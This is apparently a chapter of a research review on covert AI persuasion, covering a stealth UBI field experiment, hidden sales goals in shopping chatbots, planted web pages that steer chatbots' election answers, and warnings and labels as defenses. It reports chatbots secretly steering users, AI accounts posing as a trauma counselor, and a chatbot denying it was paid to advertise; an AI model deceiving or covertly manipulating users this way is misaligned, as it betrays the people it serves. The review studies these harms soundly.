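### Eight weeks with a hidden goal

For their field experiment, Velez and colleagues built an assistant that resembled commercial products, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences to give the new assistant some initial information about them.

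Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the assistant. The researchers paid them to complete weekly tasks with it, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during this period. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
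|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI) when an opening arose | Impressions of autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Impressions of autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against the user's view of UBI |

The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI) because they wanted a topic that would favor persuasion. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it can easily come up in everyday conversations. In the stealth group, 903 people had an assistant that argued against UBI and 519 had one that argued for it. For people who started out neutral, the side the assistant argued was random.

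The instructions allowed the assistant to raise UBI at most once per conversation, and only where it fit. A separate model checked whether each remark seemed forced. If a forced remark came in the last paragraph of a reply, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

All participants could earn $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. They answered three questions about UBI before the final conversation and again after it. The first set of answers measured the effect of the eight weeks, and the second measured the effect of open persuasion.

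### How many people received the argument

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end of the study, the assistant had mentioned UBI in conversation with 60% of the stealth group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

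Even with this help, UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Arguments for UBI were easier to slip in than arguments against it. People whose assistant supported UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose assistant opposed it. The remarks against UBI also tended to be weaker, because they often acknowledged its benefits before expressing doubts.

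In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, about the length of a single message from one of the debaters in the British comparison. In the open conversation, they totaled 212 words.

Assignment to the stealth group moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the assistant argued for. This is about 0.05 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to one person in twenty shifting by one point. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.000 to 0.069, and the p-value is .025 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .05, so the effect is only just statistically significant.

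The stealth assistant's effect is clearly small, however. Even the top of the interval is about a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of one open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, the stealth assistant's effect was 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

The researchers also asked one of the UBI questions every week. None of the seven weekly surveys showed a significant effect, and the estimates didn't grow over time.

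### From assignment to receipt

The 0.034 SD figure is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to the stealth assistant. It includes the many people who never saw an argument about UBI. To estimate the effect on those who did, researchers divide this figure by how much assignment changed the chance of seeing one.

Assignment raised that chance by 51 percentage points among people who completed the final survey. This is lower than the 60% exposure figure mainly because it counts only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, not every mention of UBI. The calculation is:

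0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Statisticians call the result a complier average causal effect, where "compliers" are people who receive a treatment if and only if they are assigned to it. It relies on the assumption that being in the stealth group affected opinions only through these conversations. A remark that mentioned UBI without taking the assigned side could break that assumption, but it probably wouldn't change the result much.

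If rarity alone explained the weak result, people who received the argument would have moved by about 0.36 SD, like those in the open conversation. The effect of assignment would then have been about 0.18 SD (0.36 × 0.51), but the actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. People in the open conversation gave their opinions immediately afterward, while someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening to bring up UBI within a day of completing the final survey. For them, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 SD.

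The published estimates can be arranged to show roughly what each difference contributes:

| What the estimate measures | Effect on opinion (SD) | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to the stealth assistant | 0.034 | |
| Receiving its argument at some point | 0.068 | 2.0 times |
| Receiving its argument, for people with an opening in the last day | 0.14 | 2.1 times |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 | 2.6 times |

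On these figures, rarity, delay and the weakness of the remarks themselves each at least halved the effect. This breakdown is approximate, because people with a recent opening had chosen to talk about money or work and so weren't a random group, and because the researchers decided to examine them only after seeing the data.

Nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. The researchers canceled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth effect was so small. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same share lasted here, the open conversation would still have an effect of about 0.14 SD, twice that of receiving the stealth argument. The tenfold difference between stealth and open persuasion therefore partly reflects when the researchers surveyed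 participants.

Velez and colleagues tested whether repetition compensated for short remarks. They used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the assistant the most openings for persuasion. In the stealth group, the third of people with the most predicted openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Those with the most predicted openings were no more persuaded, which the researchers take as a sign that repetition did not help.

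This is weak evidence against an effect of repetition. The average stealth participant had about 1.2 persuasive conversations, so the average shift per conversation was less than 0.03 SD. If every conversation had counted equally, the top third would have shifted only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and an experiment of this size could easily miss that difference.

### The social media test

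Before the field experiment, the researchers had both models argue openly about UBI with paid participants. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD, so a lack of persuasive ability doesn't explain the small effect in the field experiment.

The researchers also tested a hidden instruction on a topic that users did discuss. During the introductory weeks, they randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the assistant and paid them to talk to it about social media. One version gave a balanced account of how social media affects mental health. The other argued that the effects were good and steered web searches toward favorable evidence. It had instructions not to bring up harms or reveal its aim.

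The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. The effect was clearest on statements about harm. For example, people who had used the one-sided version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, and the difference was still detectable eight weeks after the first survey.

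Velez and colleagues present the test as close to open persuasion, because they directed people to a topic and the assistant argued about it at length. But the users didn't know that the assistant had a side, so the test also measured covert persuasion. Its effect was five times that of the UBI remarks, even though it was measured against an assistant that discussed the same subject fairly. The brevity of the UBI remarks and the shortage of openings for them therefore explain their weak effect better than the hidden aim does.

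The test has its own limits. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and the first survey took place while the instructions were still active. Opinions about social media may also be easier or harder to change than opinions about UBI.

### What users noticed

The stealth assistant made people slightly suspicious. They agreed more than the control group that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points) or keep using it (by 0.14 points). All four differences were narrowly significant after correcting for the number of questions (p = .049).

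These averages include people who never saw a remark about UBI. If only those who saw one became more suspicious, their ratings of persuasive intent would have risen by about a quarter of a point.

Measured trust did not fall. It was 0.026 SD higher in the stealth group than among people with an unmodified assistant, a difference well within the range of chance, and the two groups sent similar numbers of messages. People could find the assistant more biased and still trust it as much because they used it for many things, and an occasional opinion about UBI gave them no reason to doubt its advice on other subjects, such as travel.

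People also changed their views when they recognized that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher than the chat about autumn for trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher for bias, yet their views moved ten times as far as the stealth group's. An operator may therefore lose more influence by hiding its aim, which weakens the chatbot's arguments, than by letting users notice it.

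Velez and colleagues argue that stealth persuasion also has a commercial cost, since users who sense an agenda may leave. To test whether heavier persuasion would put people off more, they used the open-persuasion instructions to generate new replies to 437 of the stealth group's opening messages. A model trained to predict people's preferences scored the original stealth replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the new ones. This suggests that a company couldn't make its chatbot argue harder without making it less pleasant to use.

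The evidence that users would leave is weaker. The stealth group said they were less inclined to continue, but their use didn't fall noticeably. Paying participants for ten conversations a week may have hidden a decline, and the consent form had warned everyone that they might encounter persuasive information. Ordinary users would have no such warning, but they could switch to a competitor without losing any money.

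### How often people talk to chatbots about politics

A chatbot's opportunities to persuade depend on what its users discuss. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

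Political topics were also rare in the field experiment. During the eight weeks, about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, while everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%. Most political issues would therefore have been even harder to raise than UBI.

However, a small share of conversations can reach a large share of people. The stealth group had about 65 conversations each, which is how a topic that appeared in 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of users. At Claude's September rate, someone with 65 conversations would have about a 28% chance of having at least one about an election, assuming that everyone was equally likely to bring up the subject. The true figure is probably lower, because people who follow politics raise it again and again. (The same calculation for UBI gives 89%, well above the actual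 60%.)

The September figures also understate use near an election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. The share devoted to elections had risen about tenfold in less than six weeks.

Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of usage data from Anthropic, also found that people sought information more than recommendations. A user who asks only for information can still get a slanted answer, as the two replies about free buses show. The rarity of requests for voting advice is therefore a poor guide to how many people a slant could reach.

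Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Many voters know little about the choices in these contests and have no strong preference. Someone who photographs a ballot and asks a chatbot to explain it gives the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them, which the UBI assistant usually lacked.

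### The dispute over real-world influence

Simon thinks persuading people is much easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI would cost $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Language models produce arguments almost for free, but the cost of reaching voters offsets much of the saving.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli concludes that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have already agreed to pay attention.

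The low response to text messages supports that argument better than the election results do. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the stealth experiment estimated a shift of one percentage point for a UBI ballot, which would be impossible to detect within a four-point polling error. AI-generated ads also don't involve a conversation. Most of Tadepalli's examples concern campaigns and propagandists trying to reach strangers, whereas a company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention.

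This is why the UBI experiment is better evidence about chatbot companies. The assistant had regular users who trusted it somewhat, but its influence was small because too few of their conversations were about UBI. A company could have its chatbot bring up politics unprompted, but people notice this quickly, as they did when Grok brought up South Africa.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments. Linch estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of a typical person and a typical professional. The estimate covers a broad set of skills, including building relationships and capturing attention, so it's compatible with AI beating experts in a timed written conversation.

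The same article describes an exception, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more successful than about 98% of human users. They also used false identities, including that of a trauma counselor. Users of the forum had chosen the topic and asked for counterarguments, which supports the idea that covert persuasion works much better when people raise the subject themselves.

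Velez and colleagues recognize that a determined company might persuade more effectively than their assistant did. They tested a single issue, used a deliberately restrained prompt, and didn't train the models to persuade. Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% in the *Science* study, but if that gain carried over in full, it would increase the stealth effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD. Longer arguments or more openings would probably add more, but both would be easier to detect.

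A company could also make its chatbot favor one political side across many issues. This would create far more opportunities for persuasion than UBI did, and each answer could remain mild, but the researchers point out that it would also give outside auditors more chances to find the bias. They suggest that a company might also use biased sources, which would leave no suspicious instruction in the system prompt.

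Eight weeks is short compared with how long people may use the same assistant, and many participants had even less exposure because they first encountered UBI in the last three weeks. Influence might build up over years, but the British studies found that most of the effect of even a long conversation disappears within months. A chatbot would have to keep repeating its message to maintain a shift in opinion, let alone increase it.

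On the other hand, several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to use the assistant, promoted economic topics, and picked an issue that politicians of both parties have supported in some form. They expect smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections, partly because people who discuss politics with chatbots tend to follow it closely and have firmer opinions. This seems right for a presidential race but is less convincing for a race between two judges most voters have never heard of.

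Even a small effect could decide a close election. Suppose a third of voters use a slanted chatbot and it changes the votes of 1% of them, all in the same direction. The favored side gains about 0.33 percentage points and the other side loses as much, so the margin changes by about 0.67 points, which is more than the winning margin in some elections. But the estimate of 1 percentage point comes from a hypothetical ballot on UBI, and its confidence interval includes zero, so the calculation shows what is possible rather than what is likely.

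The experiment also tested only arguments against what people believed. A chatbot that adapts its stance to the user doesn't need to steer the conversation to a chosen subject, because it can agree with any opinion the user mentions. A lack of openings would therefore limit it much less than it limited the UBI assistant.

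## Sponsors, campaigns and hidden sales goals

A chatbot with something to sell can raise its subject more easily than the assistant that slipped in remarks about universal basic income, because shoppers ask it what to buy.

Companies other than a chatbot's maker can also slant its answers, as can political campaigns. A business that deploys someone else's model, such as a retailer or an airline, writes the system prompt and can instruct the model to favor certain products. An advertiser can pay for placement next to the answers or inside them. A campaign or a company can also publish web pages in the hope that chatbots will find and repeat them. This requires no access to the chatbot, and its maker may not know the pages' purpose.

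Models usually comply when a business asks them to promote something. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test of 23 leading models in which most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after the operator gently encouraged it. The paper also describes a simple defense, though users have to suspect something before they think of using it. When users added a short request for a table, ten open models made sponsored recommendations 47 times less often, and two OpenAI models stopped making them.

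### A bookstore with hidden favorites

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book that they expected to receive. Some used a search engine and others used a chatbot based on one of five recent models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

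| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
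| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade produced a large increase, which was similar for all five models.

The persuasive chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book and played down the others, but they rarely fabricated anything outright. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to its rivals or described them flatly. This is hard for a shopper to detect, because a lukewarm description can seem candid. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the experiment can't show that the caveats caused the choices.

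Instructing the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive. Its advantage over the neutral chatbot fell from 34 percentage points to 14, partly because it made fewer personal appeals and described the other books more fully. The effect was still substantial, and only 14.6% of participants reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot wasn't told to hide its aim.

The accuracy figures count everyone who reported no bias as zero. This probably understates awareness in the group that saw labels, because someone could notice the word "Sponsored" without concluding that the chatbot was biased. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. (The next section returns to labels and warnings.)

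After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That seems generous, because most people in every group gave up their book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalog was $7.40. Participants apparently weren't very attached even to books they had chosen for themselves. Following the chatbot's advice also cost them nothing, and people may be more careful with their own money.

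The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the groups with persuasive chatbots, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had previously kept it. With the search engine, it fell by 1 point, which could easily be chance. People may resent steering more when it comes from something that seemed to be advising them.

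*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a simpler choice. In it, 528 people in Britain talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The assistant was instructed to favor one of them subtly, without lying. The share of participants who chose a given novel was 36 percentage points higher when the assistant favored it than when it favored the other.

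This figure compares two opposite pushes. If a neutral assistant's result would have been halfway between them, each push shifted the result by about 18 points, much less than the openly persuasive bookseller did. The purchase was also hypothetical.

About 39% of participants didn't notice the steering, even though the instructions had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books. Those who did notice were still more likely to choose the favored novel.

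### Bad advice and hidden advertisements

A sponsored novel does little harm to the reader, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested choices with worse outcomes. Its 233 participants each faced hypothetical problems about either money or relationships, and each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial problems, the harmful options included products that didn't exist and products beyond what the person needed.

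When the chatbot had a hidden goal, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of financial cases, compared with 28% when it was neutral. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%, with no explanation for the difference.) In relationship cases, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the chatbot a list of established manipulation tactics did not increase harmful choices, so an operator wouldn't need expertise in psychology.

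Most participants still found the manipulative chatbot helpful. In the financial group, 87% did, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though this rose to 29% when the chatbot had the list of tactics. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied trust more closely in *GenAI Advertising*. They built a chatbot that worked personalized product mentions into its answers, and 179 people used it for tasks such as planning and writing. It once inserted a plug for the design software Canva into a teacher's cover letter, as if the teacher had written it.

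Participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful with unlabeled ads than with no ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Labeled ads scored lower than unlabeled ones, although about half of the participants shown a label didn't notice it. Once participants learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative or intrusive. One reported that the chatbot denied being paid to advertise when they asked.

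These comparisons are imprecise because each of the six groups had only about 30 people. They suggest that trust depends on whether users recognize the ads, not on whether the answers contain them. If so, a company that used trust ratings to decide whether its advertising was acceptable would get better ratings by hiding the ads.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* measured how hidden incentives affect users' beliefs. 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions had a hidden goal that served the operator, such as encouraging people to invest more, even at high risk. Others had a hidden goal meant to benefit the user, or no hidden goal. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

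The average change was 3.3 points and the median was close to zero, but individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The average combines people whose chatbots had opposite goals, so it doesn't measure the effect of a harmful incentive.

The researchers also ran four existing methods for judging manipulation and persuasion on the transcripts. Flags for manipulative language were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). A company that screens its chatbot for manipulative wording could therefore miss the conversations that change beliefs most.

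Language models did better when asked to predict each person's new rating, with correlations of around 0.4. According to the abstract, the models underestimated belief change, but in the detailed results two of the four overestimated it.

### Advertising in the major chatbots

Tang and colleagues reported in 2024 that Microsoft's Copilot and Poe, a chatbot service from Quora, were using people's chat history to personalize ads. Google introduced ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. It had expanded them to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

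Major companies have changed their attitude to advertising in chats. Salvi and colleagues note that these companies previously described it as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

When OpenAI announced its test of ads in ChatGPT, it said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers and not let them influence what it says. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain ad-free.

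If OpenAI keeps that promise, the bookstore experiment's 61% is a poor guide to the effect of ads in ChatGPT. The version that only listed sponsored books first is a closer comparison, and it had little effect. But the promise covers only ads in ChatGPT. A business that builds a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model writes its own system prompt, and its customers may be unable to tell whether that prompt contains a sales goal.

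### Politicians and the pages that chatbots read

*US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from a July New York Times report) describes a new industry called answer engine optimization. The industry helps candidates change chatbots' answers by changing the web pages that chatbots find.

Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for Missouri's state legislature, used a tool called CampSight to find out how chatbots described him. At first, a chatbot recommended his opponent to primary voters, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, the chatbot's answers favored him.

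Lloyd's case is striking but weak evidence, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. To measure the edit's effect, someone would have to ask the question many times before and after it, and do the same for a candidate who changed nothing. Lloyd's page may also have made the answer better informed, but a voter would still have no reason to suspect that Lloyd had written the page partly for the chatbot.

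The people who sell these tools are confident that they work. CampSight comes from Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits candidates, and its chief technology officer told Marketplace, in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), that candidates have "an immense amount of control". On its website, CampSight invites campaigns to control their "AI narrative" and says this isn't advertising. But Beth Simone Noveck, a professor who studies democracy and AI, told the Times that the models' unpredictability makes the process very hard to control. AI companies told the news site NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation, including by political actors.

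Candidates also have a defensive reason to watch what chatbots tell voters. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May, the think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI answers about the vote were inaccurate. Some chatbots invented candidates or financial scandals.

Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates, found that text added to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. Planted pages may face less competition from news outlets, since CampSight's team told Stocktonia, a local news site, that popular chatbots often left out publications with paywalls and news companies that had sued AI firms.

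Even a small website can become a frequent source for chatbots' answers about elections. Ben Torres Ezrick, who has worked in the technology industry, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for the Ballot Brief, a site he hoped chatbots would use. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to The Washington Post's election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied more on established nonprofit voter guides but often linked to the site in a second round of tests, according to an excerpt quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026).

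The Post found several errors on the site. For example, the Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the investigation, *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026). Although this was a mistake, a deliberately slanted profile could reach voters in the same way.

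A firm called Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages to shape chatbots' answers about Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate in Massachusetts, as EconoTimes reported in *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race*. Reuters, which broke the story, did not establish that the campaign had accepted the proposal. *The AI at Google is being manipulated* (2026), a repost of a BBC investigation, describes companies also planting material to bias chatbots' answers on health and personal finance.

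These measurements concern what chatbots tell people, and none shows that a voter changed their mind. A citation may have little influence if the answer also draws on other sources.

### One purchase or a lasting opinion

Covert persuasion should succeed more easily in shopping than in politics. A seller needs only one decision, often made minutes after the conversation. A political campaign usually needs an opinion to last until an election, and most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. A seller can also quickly see from its sales whether the steering works, while a campaign can't check how the people it steered voted because ballots are secret.

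In the experiments, covert persuasion changed book choices more than votes, but much of the gap seems to come from timing and attention, not from any special resistance to political persuasion. The chatbot that hid its sales goal increased sponsored choices by 14 percentage points over a neutral one, while the stealth assistant shifted a hypothetical vote on basic income by 1 point. However, the readers chose a book right after a conversation about books, and the open conversation about basic income, also measured immediately, shifted the vote by 21 points.

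*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) provides a better comparison because it measured product choices and beliefs in the same people. The 576 participants discussed sustainable shopping with a text chatbot or one of four speaking avatars, including a beluga whale, or had no conversation. They then chose between two products in each of four pairs, where one product had less packaging than the other.

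People who talked to an avatar made 0.4 to 0.6 more sustainable choices, out of four, than people who had no conversation. But no avatar detectably changed support for climate policies or denial of climate change, and only the whale avatar improved general attitudes toward green products. This supports the idea that specific choices are easier to influence than broader beliefs.

However, the product choices matched the conversation unusually closely, and nobody bought anything. The text chatbot had no detectable effect on these choices, so the result may not apply to the chatbots most people use. Two months later, people assigned to the whale were still making more sustainable choices than those who had no conversation, although they had been offered another session in between.

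None of these experiments gave the same chatbot a hidden sales goal and a hidden political goal and measured both effects at the same intervals. Without such an experiment, it will be hard to tell whether differences in the results come from the subject of the persuasion or from when the effects were measured.

Some political decisions also resemble purchases. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about an obscure race and vote a minute later. A campaign in that race would need to reach the voter only once, and the change in the voter's opinion wouldn't have to last.

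## Warnings, audits and model rules as protection

A voter who asks a chatbot about two candidates for judge and votes a minute later is unlikely to discover that the answer was slanted. A warning might make the voter more skeptical, but the voter would still have to work out which parts of the answer to doubt. An outside auditor can look for a slant in advance by comparing many answers, provided the auditor gets the same answers as voters. Developers can also train models not to mislead people. This would protect users who never think about the problem, but only if the model can detect misleading answers.

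### Warnings before a conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a four-sentence warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbots argued against participants' opinions, or for a randomly chosen side if participants were near the middle of the scale. Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

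Some participants in the second study also learned which side the chatbot had instructions to argue. The extra detail made no detectable difference, though it seems much more useful than a general warning. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the more specific one reduced it by 3.5.

The headline figure of about half may overstate how much the warnings helped. People who saw no warning moved by about 8.4 points, and the warnings reduced that change by about 2 points on average, or roughly a quarter. The two figures can differ because the chatbots' influence varied a lot between topics, so averaging percentages gives a different result from averaging points. The 8.4 is also very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3), and some of it may be the usual tendency of extreme ratings to move toward the middle. The warnings clearly helped, but it's hard to say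 by what proportion.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison used a more pointed message. Each of the 2,144 American participants discussed an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to correct it truthfully. Before the conversation, some read that the model's training data favored sources aligned with the opposing party. A stronger message added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

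Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan message and 0.86 after the stronger one, making the chatbot 23% and 28% less persuasive. Another group read only a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Both partisan messages reduced persuasion significantly more than that general warning did.

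In the transcripts, people who had seen the stronger message wrote more and argued back more, and they showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or disengaging. This suggests that the message worked by prompting people to argue, which fits the theory that people resist persuasion once they recognize an attempt to persuade them.

However, the chatbot in this experiment was right, at least by the standards of most academic economists. Among people who had strongly believed a misconception, 34% gave it up completely when they saw no warning, compared with 22% after the stronger message. A warning that protects people from a dishonest chatbot can therefore also make them less likely to accept corrections from an honest one. The messages also slightly reduced general trust in AI chatbots. Orchinik and Rand's results don't show whether their own warning makes people resist accurate corrections,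 because most of their topics had reasonable arguments on both sides.

A longer lesson may help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and persuasive AI then influenced them less. They also rated their own AI literacy higher, but neither those ratings nor their trust in AI explained the reduced persuasion, so it's unclear what they learned that protected them.

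### Why some warnings fail

Warnings did not reduce the influence of the biased autocomplete assistant. In the bookstore experiment, the warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the persuasive chatbot's advantage over the neutral one by about a sixth, which was not significant.

Nobody appears to have tested the same warning on autocomplete and on a chatbot, so explanations for these differences are conjecture. They may arise because people can argue with a chatbot, as the warned users in the economics experiment did, while someone writing an essay with autocomplete has nobody to argue with and may just need the next sentence.

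The political chatbots also mostly argued against what participants believed, so the warnings gave people a reason to keep their existing opinions. Shoppers choosing a book may have had no favorite to defend. The wording could also matter, because saying that someone may have told the AI to manipulate you suggests a motive, while "bias" can sound like a technical fault. The autocomplete experiments may also have missed a small benefit.

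If warnings work mainly by helping people defend their existing opinions, they will do little against stance adaptation, because a suspicious user would have to argue against their own view. Sun and Wang advise disclosing adaptation, but none of these experiments warned people that a chatbot was moving toward their opinions.

People also need some way to check what they read. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose a fictional disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in pictures of tissue. An AI gave them advice that contained systematic errors. Warnings about AI errors made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias and repeat its mistakes later, when they worked alone. But in the third experiment, even participants who had seen a warning made more errors than people who had no AI help.

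Those participants could see the correct answer by looking at the picture, but a person reading about rent control can't do that and may not notice a slant. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, researchers gave people neutral, liberal or conservative advice on a morally sensitive health question. The median participant called the advice politically unbiased in all three cases, and people's bias ratings were no different for liberal advice than for neutral advice.

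### Labeling messages as written by AI

Labels that identify text as AI-written are easier to require than warnings about persuasion, and some laws require them (covered in the next two sections). In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

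On average, the messages increased support by 9.7 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it probably doesn't reduce persuasion by more than about 2 points. About 95% of people who saw the label believed it, so the result was not due to people ignoring it.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, and another in which the label made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, the word "expert" may have made the AI label less off-putting. They also collected their data in mid-2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

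The more basic problem with labeling chatbots as AI is that users already know they are talking to an AI. The label leaves out the aim, slant or tailoring that makes persuasion covert.

### Warnings during a conversation

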